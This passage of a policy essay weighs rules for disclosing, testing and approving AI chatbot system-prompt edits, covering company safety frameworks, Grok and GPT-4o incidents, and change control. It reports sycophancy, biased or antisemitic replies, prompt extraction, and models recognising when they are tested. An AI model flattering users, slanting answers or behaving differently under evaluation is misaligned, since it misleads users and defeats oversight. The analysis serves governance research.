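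Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce", but the public should have some insight into how they train and test their models. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, thought companies might be wary of letting the agency write the rules while critics accuse it of becoming political. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, objected that the bill would mainly create new grounds for suing AI companies.

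Burtell and Mahmood also expect more disclosure to help people sue, but they see this as an advantage. If every company has to publish its safeguards, a court can compare a defendant's practices with those of its competitors. Burtell and Mahmood would require companies to disclose system specifications, safety plans, evaluation results and reports of serious incidents, and would protect employees who report violations. They don't want the government to decide which values a model should have. They name hidden system prompts as a source of bias, but their recommendations don't specifically require companies to publish them.

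The AI Futures Project asks companies to publish their system prompts along with their model specifications. It would allow redactions where publication would be dangerous, for example if a specification listed secret bomb-making techniques that the model must not reveal. The company would then explain the redaction and could ask outside experts to confirm that the hidden passage contained nothing else.

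In a letter to AI companies released by the Office of Sen. Britt, four senators from both parties compared reports on AI models to nutrition labels and said that companies must keep monitoring their models and disclose new developments that affect users' safety. On 24 September 2026, the same senators announced a bill under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Semafor).

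| Proposal | Would companies have to publish prompts? | Would they have to test each prompt change? | Would someone else have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Burtell and Mahmood | Not specifically | No, but they would publish evaluation results | No |
| House bill | Not specifically | No, but they would publish evaluation results | No |
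| Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups | No | No, but independent auditors would examine models | No |

The full duty to disclose, test and approve therefore goes well beyond what these campaigners and legislators want. Their arguments about hidden influence and broken promises support disclosure most directly. The letter to the Senate comes closest to requiring tests, since it calls for outside examination of models before deployment, but an audit of a new model could leave later prompt edits unchecked. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log prompt changes within a fixed period and repeat their full evaluations only after larger shifts in behaviour. Supporters of mandatory approval need a further argument, and could point to the May 2025 edit to Grok, which one person apparently made without approval.

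### Whether anyone could detect a breach

A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that carmakers could also lie about emissions and food companies about calories, yet most companies are honest about most things because lying is risky. It also proposes legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. An engineer who discovered a secret specification could report it, and the company might face charges of securities fraud.

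Whistleblowing works best against a large scheme. Retraining a model to follow secret orders takes weeks and involves many employees, any of whom might report it, whereas one person can edit a prompt, and the edit may last only a few hours. Employees also can't report an instruction they don't know about. When a code update revived Grok's old instructions in July 2025, employees could have believed the published prompt was still accurate.

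Outsiders could instead ask a chatbot the same questions every day and look for changes in its answers. Researchers have developed efficient ways to do this, but a change in the answers does not reveal its cause. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they cannot tell from outside whether a closed model itself has changed or something around it. If a regulator relied only on such tests, a company accused of hiding a prompt edit could say that it had retrained the model or adjusted a filter.

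The companies' contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine companies in the Scorecard restrict outside testing or have terms that could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, while the other five restrict using their services to develop competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want the law to protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

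A regulator with access to company records would have a better chance, because it could compare the published prompt with the text the company's servers actually sent to the model and check the change log to see who made each edit. For this to work, companies would have to keep both records, which the House bill does not itself require. The comparison would also have to cover everything that adds instructions to the model's input. The AI Futures Project notes that the South Africa instruction may have entered Grok through a separate tool, in which case publishing the main prompt would not have exposed it.

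The group also concedes that a patient company could avoid a prompt disclosure rule by training a bias into the model. The result would probably be subtler than Grok's replies about South Africa. The group therefore wants model specifications published too, but a regulator would find it harder to check whether a company had trained its model to follow the specification than to compare two versions of a prompt.

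## The case for leaving prompt changes to the companies

The argument for self-regulation starts with the fact that many prompt edits are trivial. In April 2026 Willison quoted a line from the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, an instruction for GPT-5.5 never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. If the law required a test report and a second signature for every such line, staff might delay harmless fixes or save them up for large updates, where a bad line is harder to spot.

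The number of prompt edits that companies would have to disclose and test depends on the scope of the rule. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted between one and three updates for each of five Claude models in Anthropic's public log, which would be a small burden. xAI, by contrast, changed Grok's published prompt on three days in one week. Neither count includes experiments or products with unpublished prompts.

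A company's own staff are usually best placed to see why its model misbehaves. In July 2025, people asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When people asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said. In its prompt, xAI told Grok to answer from its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to the line about identity. An outside reviewer judging those edits would have had to work out how Grok's search tool, its prompt and that week's news had combined.

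Some edits can't wait for a reviewer. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its safety policy includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for dealing with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that defeat a model's safeguards. If engineers can't patch a jailbreak immediately, Anthropic plans to adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy. If it had needed outside approval, people would have spent longer with the unedited version. This is a good argument against compulsory approval before release, but not against a log or a notice that the company publishes the next day.

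Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful with prompt changes. Anthropic restored Claude Code's default reasoning effort after users complained, without a regulator's involvement. After Grok's antisemitic replies, Willison warned that xAI would have to do much better if it expected developers to build on its models. But customers will only complain or leave over changes they notice and dislike. The trial users of the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, and a 3% loss in coding ability is hard for one person to see. Commercial pressure probably works well when an assistant becomes slow or forgetful, but badly when it becomes flattering or partisan.

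### What fixed rules might cost

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. OpenAI's April 2025 model update gives this some support. The company's release process had no sycophancy evaluation, and a legislator writing a list of compulsory tests that spring might well have left it out too. OpenAI could then have passed every test and released the same model. This objection applies to a fixed list of tests, but a requirement to record who approved a prompt change would not go out of date in the same way.

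Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure laws would burden small firms more than large ones. The article appeared on the site of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a stake in the question. Disclosure laws usually penalise companies for inaccurate or incomplete information, Perault writes, so companies have to pay people to check everything they disclose. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a startup may have no general counsel and would have to take engineers off the product to gather the information. If each state wrote its own law, the startup would have to repeat the work in different forms. Perault expects this to leave the market with fewer, larger companies, and also argues that some mandates would violate free speech.

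Perault would accept a short fact sheet for each base model, a model that other developers build on. It might list the training data's end date, the release date, the languages supported, where the company is headquartered and results on standard benchmarks. The developer would have to update the sheet when it learned that a material component had changed or was wrong. A prompt edit would require an update only if it made one of those entries inaccurate, so every harmful edit made to Grok in 2025 could have left the sheet unchanged.

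Perault does not estimate the costs, and a law can reduce them by exempting small firms. The House bill's threshold of 10 million monthly users would exempt most startups, although its separate test for risky capabilities might still cover a few. The argument about small firms is stronger if a duty covers everyone who writes a system prompt, because Northline, the invented rail company, would then need a compliance process for a few sentences about refunds.

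### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

Anthropic does want some legal duties, but only for the largest developers. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in July 2025, suggests possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The proposed law would require these companies to publish a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and serious harm from models acting on their own. They would also have to publish a system card, which summarises the tests on a model, their results and the safeguards the company adopted.

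A company would publish the system card when it deployed a new model or added "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. Under the slightly looser condition in Anthropic's accompanying post, the company would update the card if it "substantially revised" the model. A prompt edit that changed a chatbot's tone, or its answers about a politician, would meet neither condition on any natural reading.

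The proposed penalties would not suit prompt failures either. Anthropic proposes making it illegal to lie about compliance and letting an attorney general seek fines for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct a violation. The known prompt failures were over within days, so if the law covered prompt changes, a company could reverse a bad one weeks before the deadline.

Anthropic's reasons for wanting a law weaken the case for purely voluntary practice. Anthropic says leading companies already publish policies like the one it describes, and argues that a legal requirement would stop them from withdrawing those policies as models become more powerful. Supporters of a binding duty on prompts likewise argue that it would stop companies from withdrawing the promises they made after their failures.

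### When the safety frameworks require a new assessment

A defender of self-regulation can reply that the companies already have written rules, mainly their safety frameworks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April, and xAI (2026) issued its latest framework on 30 June. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older.

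| Company | What triggers a new assessment after release | Who signs off | Could a prompt edit alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a "significantly more capable" model; otherwise a report on all public models every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI | An update that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards report doesn't address | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | Possible on paper |
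| Google DeepMind | A material gain in capability that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk | An internal "governance function", at least for low-risk releases | Very unlikely |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Anthropic's policy indirectly covers some prompt edits. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. If the report mentioned an instruction in Claude's prompt against helping with weapons, and somebody deleted it, Anthropic would have to disclose the deletion, but perhaps not for several months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument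 that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

OpenAI has the broadest trigger for a new assessment. It includes significant changes in the conditions under which people use an existing model, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. One of its examples is "significant new features", which a prompt can create. In July 2025 OpenAI used custom system instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, which tutors students instead of giving them answers. But a tutor is no closer to the thresholds in OpenAI's framework than an ordinary chatbot is, so study mode would not have needed a new assessment. In doubtful cases OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. The group cannot block a release, although OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

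The same framework lists security controls for OpenAI's more dangerous models, and one of them closely resembles the proposed duty. OpenAI commits to authorising, documenting, testing and approving all changes to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person, and the company must keep records and be able to reverse changes. The purpose is to protect OpenAI from attackers and disloyal employees. The framework doesn't specify whether a system prompt counts as part of an application. If it does, OpenAI has already accepted most of the duty for those models, apart from disclosure. Otherwise, OpenAI would still have trouble arguing that such a process is impractical, since it applies one to the surrounding software.

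OpenAI promises changes to the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still applying the 2025 version when it assessed its Astra model on 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Google DeepMind checks a model for capability gains after post-training, the training that follows a model's main training. A prompt edit involves no training, so it would not trigger this check. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the revised framework overall but calls its governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

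xAI's framework comes closest to the kind of behaviour that prompts change. It sorts what a model does into potential for abuse, dangerous capabilities and "concerning propensities", such as a tendency to deceive the user. One instruction could create a tendency like that, so an edit to Grok's prompt could fall within the subject of the framework. That does not tell anyone when xAI repeats its assessments or who approves them. An earlier version, which xAI (2025) issued six weeks after the July failure, covered malicious use and loss of control and described procedures that the company "may utilize".

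Companies can also rewrite these policies. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has treated the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because a developer that stopped on its own might leave the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic explained the change openly and publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. The company concludes in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers need to make a case for safety, and whether the case is good enough.

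### Why political and emotional changes fall outside

The frameworks mostly measure the most dangerous thing a model could do if misused. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker would try to achieve. A prompt edit rarely changes this maximum capability. The instruction about South Africa changed what Grok brought up when people asked about baseball, but it gave Grok no new facts or skills, so a test of that capability would give the same result before and after.

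The harms in question are also far more severe than a change of tone would normally cause. OpenAI's framework covers events that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that flatters 500 million people may do a great deal of harm in total, but the harm is gradual and the company can reverse the edit.

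OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025, saying that it did not fit these criteria and that the company would handle it through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Nine days later, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. The old category might not have helped, since a model can be sycophantic without being unusually persuasive. But the timing shows that a company can follow its framework carefully and still release a product that encourages people's impulsive decisions.

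Google DeepMind still tracks harmful manipulation, but as misuse by hostile outsiders who exploit a model's abilities on a large scale. An employee who slants the company's own chatbot doesn't fit that well. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy to meet new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach to these risks "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluating the model beforehand, because influence operations depend on how people use the system.

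The companies can reasonably defend this narrow focus. OpenAI set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A chief executive who had to approve every change of tone would have less time for the risk of biological weapons. So a company cannot cite its safety framework as evidence that it controls edits affecting politics or users' emotions. For that it needs separate rules, such as the controls Anthropic announced for Claude Code in April 2026.

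### What companies have published voluntarily

Anthropic has the longest record of publishing prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute, it released the Claude 3 prompt as a one-off in March 2024, and since August 2024 it has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps and promised to log changes to them. Outsiders can use the archive to date edits and compare versions. It shows, for example, that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic told two existing Claude models that they need not apologise to someone who was unnecessarily rude. Willison has converted the whole archive into a form that shows each change line by line.

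The archive omits tool descriptions, the API and Claude Code, which is a separate, closed-source product. In October 2025 Willison had to intercept Claude Code's prompt to read it. Readers of the archive would not have learned about the length limits that damaged Claude Code the following April.

xAI's promise of May 2025 went further in some ways. By November its GitHub repository held prompts for Grok on the web and on X, for the account that replies to posts and for a feature that explains posts. It also held the text that xAI adds when developers use Grok through the API, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published. Anyone could reuse the prompts under an open licence. When xAI corrected Grok 4's answers about its surname and opinions in July, it published the edits, so outsiders could read the exact new wording.

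However, the repository had already failed at an important moment, because the prompt published there that week lacked a line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison criticised xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested having it update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt.

OpenAI publishes no prompt for ChatGPT, but outsiders can read some of the company's instructions to its models. Willison has quoted the prompts for Codex, and found in July 2025 that ChatGPT would recite its study mode instructions when asked. OpenAI did not seem to do much to prevent this. A recited prompt is weaker evidence than a published one, because the model may recite it inaccurately and the company has not confirmed it.

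Developers who pay for OpenAI's models may not see all the instructions either. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and received the correct date, so OpenAI was probably adding its own prompt. Another user extracted what seemed to be that prompt, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison suspected the text was accurate but could not confirm it. A firm like Northline could test its own prompt thoroughly and still find its assistant behaving differently after OpenAI edited the hidden one.

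The table combines the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey with Willison's April 2026 statement that Anthropic was the only major company that published its chat prompts.

| Company | Prompt for its own chatbot | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, with dated changes | Leaves out tool descriptions; does not cover the API |
| xAI | Published in November 2025, in doubt by April 2026 | The text blamed for the July 2025 failure was missing |
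| OpenAI | Not published | Outsiders can read the instructions for Codex |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | None recorded |
| Meta, DeepSeek | Not published | Both have released model weights, and other firms that host those models write their own prompts |

Two editions of the Future of Life Institute's survey wrongly date the first Grok incident, in which the prompt shielded Musk and Trump, to February 2024. It happened in February 2025, and the Fortune article that the institute links to is dated 24 February 2025. xAI's promise to publish its prompts came three months after the incident, but the error makes it look as if the company took fifteen.

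### Careless lapses and deliberate gaps

xAI's missing text looks more like carelessness than concealment. The company quoted the unpublished instructions in its own explanation, which would be an odd thing to do if it had meant to hide them, and the old code could have brought them back without anyone thinking of the repository. A second accusation that month was weaker. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added that a display fault might have caused it. If xAI did stop updating its repository by April 2026, nobody has established whether it decided to or simply neglected the job.

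Most of the other gaps are deliberate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could have followed Anthropic in publishing their system prompts at any time since August 2024, with little engineering work. They may have had reasons not to, including worries about security and imitation. Anthropic also chooses which of its products its archive covers.

Careless and deliberate gaps in disclosure need different remedies. xAI could prevent another careless omission by automating its repository. This requires no law, but no one can make the company do it. Automation would not help where a company prefers secrecy, and Anthropic's largest competitors have not followed its example in more than two years.

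The benefits of voluntary practice are also uneven. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. These results suggest that people who use Claude benefit more from self-regulation than people who use Grok, whose prompt has caused the most serious known failures. However, the index covers far more than prompts, and its grades do not measure how well either company controls changes to them.

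## The case for regulating the whole system's behaviour

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o came from retraining, so even a strict law on system prompts would not have applied to it. Some researchers conclude that the law should target what a chatbot does, whichever part of it a company has changed. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) makes this case in response to proposals for a US regulator of advanced AI. It argues that a system prompt shows what a developer wants the model to do, but that a regulator has to examine the model's answers to find out whether it is safe.

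Supporters of regulating the whole system's behaviour still see some value in reading prompts. Dated versions can show when a company changed its instructions and how it dealt with an incident, and may expose a gap between its public promises and its practice. But an instruction's effect can depend on its wording, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards around it. For example, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt to curb the model's flattery, and then had to make further adjustments.

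### How an acceptable prompt can mislead a regulator

*Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, gives two warnings. One is that regulators may certify a chatbot for its stated good intentions. Suppose a regulator approves any chatbot whose prompt includes the instruction "be truthful". The regulator might take this to mean giving sources, admitting uncertainty or rejecting a false premise. The model responds to statistical patterns it learned in training, and may do none of these things. If nobody checks its answers, the chatbot is approved anyway, which the paper calls a "compliance illusion".

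The other warning is that a company could deliberately evade the rules by writing a prompt that satisfies the regulator and steering the model by other means, such as further training or code hidden in the prompt. Northline, the invented rail company, could instruct its assistant to explain refund rights accurately, then set its retrieval software to fetch only pages about travel vouchers. An inspector who read the prompt would find nothing wrong. Neumann and colleagues don't give an example of a company doing this to satisfy a regulator.

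### What 287 papers claim about prompts

*Prompt Governance?* provides the research behind these warnings. Neumann and colleagues searched a database of academic work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. From these they collected claims about what system-level instructions are meant to do or actually achieve, marked each as supportive or critical, and sorted them into eight goals. The last two goals in the table concern the prompt as a document, and the others concern the AI system.

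| Goal | A supportive claim | A critical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe outputs | Prompts can introduce or amplify bias |
| Accessible control | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing text | People can read the text but struggle to predict its effect |
| Adaptability to a subject, policy or persona | A prompt can turn a general model into a specialised assistant | Models "forget" instructions when the input is long |
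| Performance | Well-designed prompts improve accuracy on some tasks | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions helps keep behaviour consistent | Changing the order of instructions can change the results |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many malicious inputs | Attackers can often extract the prompt |
| Implementation: writing and maintaining prompts | Repeated trial and revision improves a prompt | Automatically written prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
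| Auditability | Documentation lets auditors trace a prompt's history | Frequent edits make it hard to tell which version was live |

A regulator most needs to know that an approved prompt will keep having the same effect. Some papers report that clear priorities keep a model consistent across subjects and through long interactions. In others, models were only moderately accurate at resolving conflicts between instructions, and sometimes followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. Additional guidelines or social cues in a user's message could also make the answers less stable.

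Most researchers who addressed the question think prompts can produce a specific behaviour (148 of 159 claims were supportive), but many doubt that a prompt's effects carry over to other models, subjects or wordings (65 of 104 claims were critical).

These are counts of claims, so a passing remark can weigh as much as a careful experiment. Many of the papers also tested models that companies have since replaced. The reported compliance of OpenAI's models with its Model Spec has risen since GPT-4o, which suggests newer models follow written instructions more reliably. Neumann and colleagues reply that better models won't solve the problem, because a regulator who reads one prompt cannot see how it combines with other companies' instructions.

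### Changes that a prompt rule would miss

The same model and prompt can give different results on different services. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A developer who moved from OpenAI's API to Azure might see more refusals without changing the prompt. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators should consider how such components, and the companies behind them, affect one another.

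A study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. Like the Silent Updates Scorecard, it found that none of them let outsiders fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service. The researchers also ran four small probes:

- One looked at replies that steer a user towards something safer without refusing.
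- Another compared DeepSeek V3 on different services.
- A third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

The probes showed that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. They couldn't establish why, because no public information linked the systems to a particular tested version. They show that behaviour can change in ways a prompt rule might miss, but not how often this happens or how much harm results.

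Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, isolated quantization as one cause. Quantization means storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits, which companies often do so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It doesn't change the training data or the prompt. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision and Gemma-4-31B at six. A third model, Bonsai-27B, was a version of Qwen retrained to work at about one bit per weight.

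In one test the models had to continue 160 articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers. Ferrara calls such answers rebuttals and used two other AI models to identify them.

| Version | Change in share of rebuttals | What replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma, compressed to about 4 bits or more | Between 1 point down and 4 points up | Little changed |
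| Qwen at 2.8 bits | Down 25 points | Mostly repetition of the article's opening |
| Qwen at 2.3 bits | Down 54 points | Mostly repetition of the article's opening |
| Gemma at 2.2 bits | Down 28 points | Endorsement of the stereotype, or compliance with the request |
| Bonsai at 1.1 bits | Down 28 points | Mostly endorsement of the stereotype |

Endorsements rose by 17 points for Gemma and 20 for Bonsai according to the main AI judge, but Gemma's rise was only 5 points according to the second judge. A person checked 80 of the English answers, none of them from Gemma.

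Ferrara's other test used 320 requests for advice, stories and posts, written in eight languages. Bonsai's rebuttal rate fell by nearly 12 points, but it mostly went along with the loaded requests without endorsing the stereotype, so counting only endorsements would have missed the change. The requests in each language concerned a different nationality, so the test cannot show whether compression does more harm in one language than another.

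*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) concludes that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that every evaluation should name that version's precision and configuration. The article also says that compressed models keep passing standard safety checks, but the results in the current version of the research paper are more mixed. The compressed model Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice bias test fell by almost 8 points. The standard checks did detect a problem, although they didn't measure the lost rebuttals.

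The results support retesting a model after heavy compression, but give little reason to repeat every test after mild compression. They come from tests of models that anyone can download, so they don't show that ChatGPT or Claude has this problem. Customers often can't tell how far a company has compressed the model they use. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the level of compression.

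### Testing a company against its own specification

To regulate behaviour, somebody has to decide what good behaviour is. That is fairly easy for bomb-making instructions and much harder for tone or politics. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes getting around this problem by having companies publish model specifications along with evidence that their models follow them. The company would still choose the standard, but outsiders could see whether it had met it.

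Part of this evidence would come from the model's behaviour. A company would report test results for each behaviour in its specification, or explain why it had not tested one, and would keep reporting after release. It would also describe serious violations and what it did about them. OpenAI's overall compliance rates are a start, but parents can't learn from a single percentage how a chatbot treats children.

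The rest would describe the company's procedures, such as who is responsible for adherence and what prevents accidental or unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Chan criticises xAI's August 2025 framework for not describing any such protection, and cites Grok's antisemitic replies that July as the result of an unauthorised edit. By xAI's account, the unauthorised edit was in May, and a code update caused the July failure. The criticism still applies, since the framework came after both.

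Chan also suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the hardware running the model produces a signed record of what it ran. Outsiders could use this record to check whether the company was using the system prompt it had published, though attestation might slow the service down.

The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Chan acknowledges. The difference between 95% and 98% adherence may be hard to interpret. Companies that have to publish their scores might write vaguer specifications or leave out the behaviours they expect to get wrong. A company that secretly trained its model to favour its chief executive would be unlikely to put that in the specification. Chan also leaves open whether the law should require any of this.

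### The reply from supporters of a prompt duty

Supporters of a prompt duty can answer that recording edits to a prompt is much easier than testing behaviour. Software can automatically save the old text, the new text, the time and the editor's name, while a behavioural test takes computing power and someone to think of the right questions. If an employee added an instruction that applied only when people asked about one candidate in a local election, a colleague reading the prompt would see it, but a tester would have to ask about that candidate to find it.

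Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* makes a more general version of this argument. A safe model and an unsafe one can behave identically in all of an auditor's tests and differ only in situations the tests don't cover, so the auditor could do everything correctly and still be unable to tell them apart. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that ordinary evaluations may not cover every kind of bad behaviour and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

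Unlike a log, tests also can't show who was responsible for a change. If the AI Futures Project is right that the prompt is the easiest place for an insider to interfere, a prompt log would record the kind of interference an impulsive employee or executive is most likely to attempt.

However, a log is useful only for the changes it covers. A log of direct edits to Grok's prompt might have contained nothing unusual in July 2025, when a code update brought the old instructions back. A prompt log also would not reveal a bias that a company had trained into its model.

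### Where the two positions agree and disagree

Supporters of regulating the whole system accept much of the proposed duty. In their review, Neumann and colleagues want companies to document each version of a prompt, the reasons for changes and the people involved in approving them. They want companies to repeat tests for unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals after changing the prompt or the setting in which people use it. They also ask companies to set clear test thresholds and meet them before releasing a prompt to the public.

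| Part of the rule | Duty on prompt changes | Whole-system regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Edits to the system prompt | Anything that affects behaviour, including training, filters and tools |
| Change log | Required | Wanted, as supporting evidence |
| Tests after a prompt edit | Required before release | Wanted, including before release |
| Approval | Someone other than the author must approve | The company records who was involved; a second person is not an explicit condition |
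| Disclosure of the prompt | Required | Useful, but does not establish safety |
| Main evidence of compliance | The company followed the procedure | The system behaves acceptably |

The last row of the table shows the real disagreement. If an employee at Northline skips the required review and adds a harmless sentence about luggage, Northline has broken a procedural duty, but a regulator concerned only with behaviour would have no complaint. If Northline discloses, tests and approves an edit, and the assistant then starts giving injured passengers dangerous advice, the company has followed the procedure but failed a behavioural standard.

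A law could include both kinds of obligation. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log changes to filters, retrieval, tools, routing and computing budgets as well as prompts. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to log the length limits it added to Claude Code's prompt and its earlier cut to the program's default reasoning effort.

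## How software teams control changes, and whether it prevents failures

Logs, repeated tests and approval by a second person come from software engineering, where teams call them change control. The US government definition in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* covers everything from proposing and justifying a change to testing and reviewing it. A binding duty would in effect extend this method to prompts. The case for doing so depends on how well change control works for software and how closely a prompt resembles software.

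### One edit from request to review

Suppose the manager of Northline's help desk finds the travel assistant long-winded and wants to add the line "Answer in no more than three sentences" to its prompt. The manager files a request with the new wording, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible.

An engineer then does an impact analysis, working out what else the change might affect before anyone makes it. Refund rules have conditions that may not fit into three sentences. The new limit might also compete with the instruction to give injured passengers the emergency number first. The engineer records both risks.

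A colleague who did not write the line reviews it next. The colleague reads the whole prompt as the model will receive it, because a sentence that is harmless alone can conflict with an earlier one, The colleague asks for an exception for injuries. Northline then runs its regression test, the two hundred questions about refunds and injuries, on the old and new prompts. Nine of the new answers leave out the deadline for claiming a refund. The engineer adds a second exception, for claims, and runs the test again. The revised prompt passes, so the head of customer service signs off on the change.

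The software is set to use the new prompt in one conversation in ten for the first few days. Northline has decided in advance that a rise of more than a fifth in the share of passengers who ask for a human would count as trouble. On the second day the rise exceeds that limit, and the software automatically puts everyone back on the old prompt. Staff read the conversations and find that the assistant had stopped telling wheelchair users to book help a day ahead, which nobody had included in the test.

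The change log now records the request, both wordings, the test results, the approval and the rollback. At a review after the failure, the team adds twenty questions about disabled access to the regression test for future edits. Software teams try to run such reviews without blaming anyone, so that people will admit what they did. The edit still failed, but it reached only a tenth of passengers for two days.

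### Who approves, and how quickly

The colleague's review is an example of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should control a change from start to finish. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research group that studies how organisations build and release software. According to its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), regulatory frameworks such as the payment card industry's security standard often require someone other than the author to approve a change. DORA points out that separation of duties doesn't need a committee. A teammate can approve the change in the program that stores the text, which also records who approved it.

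This rule is much harder to evade when the software enforces it. Without enforcement, anyone with enough access can skip the approval step, as someone at xAI did in May 2025. If the software blocks unapproved changes, that person needs an accomplice or a way to bypass the block.

Teams don't give every change the same treatment. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three classes:

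| Class | How approval works | An example at Northline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The company approves this type of change in advance | Updating the dates of the holiday timetable |
| Normal | Someone assesses and approves each change | The three-sentence limit |
| Emergency | A few people approve quickly, and a fuller review may follow | Blocking a trick that makes the assistant reveal other passengers' bookings |

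The emergency class addresses the objection that some prompt edits can't wait, but it is the easiest class to abuse, since an employee in a hurry can call almost anything an emergency. DORA advises companies to make the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too. It also warns that reviewers who must give every change the same scrutiny have too little time for the risky ones.

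### What the standards require

The most detailed rules are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three of its controls cover most of Northline's process:

- CM-3 tells an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. It must then review each proposed change, approve or reject it, record the decision, keep the records and oversee the process through a designated body.
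- CM-4 requires an analysis of possible effects on security and privacy before the change.
- CM-5 requires limits on who can make changes, both physically and through software.

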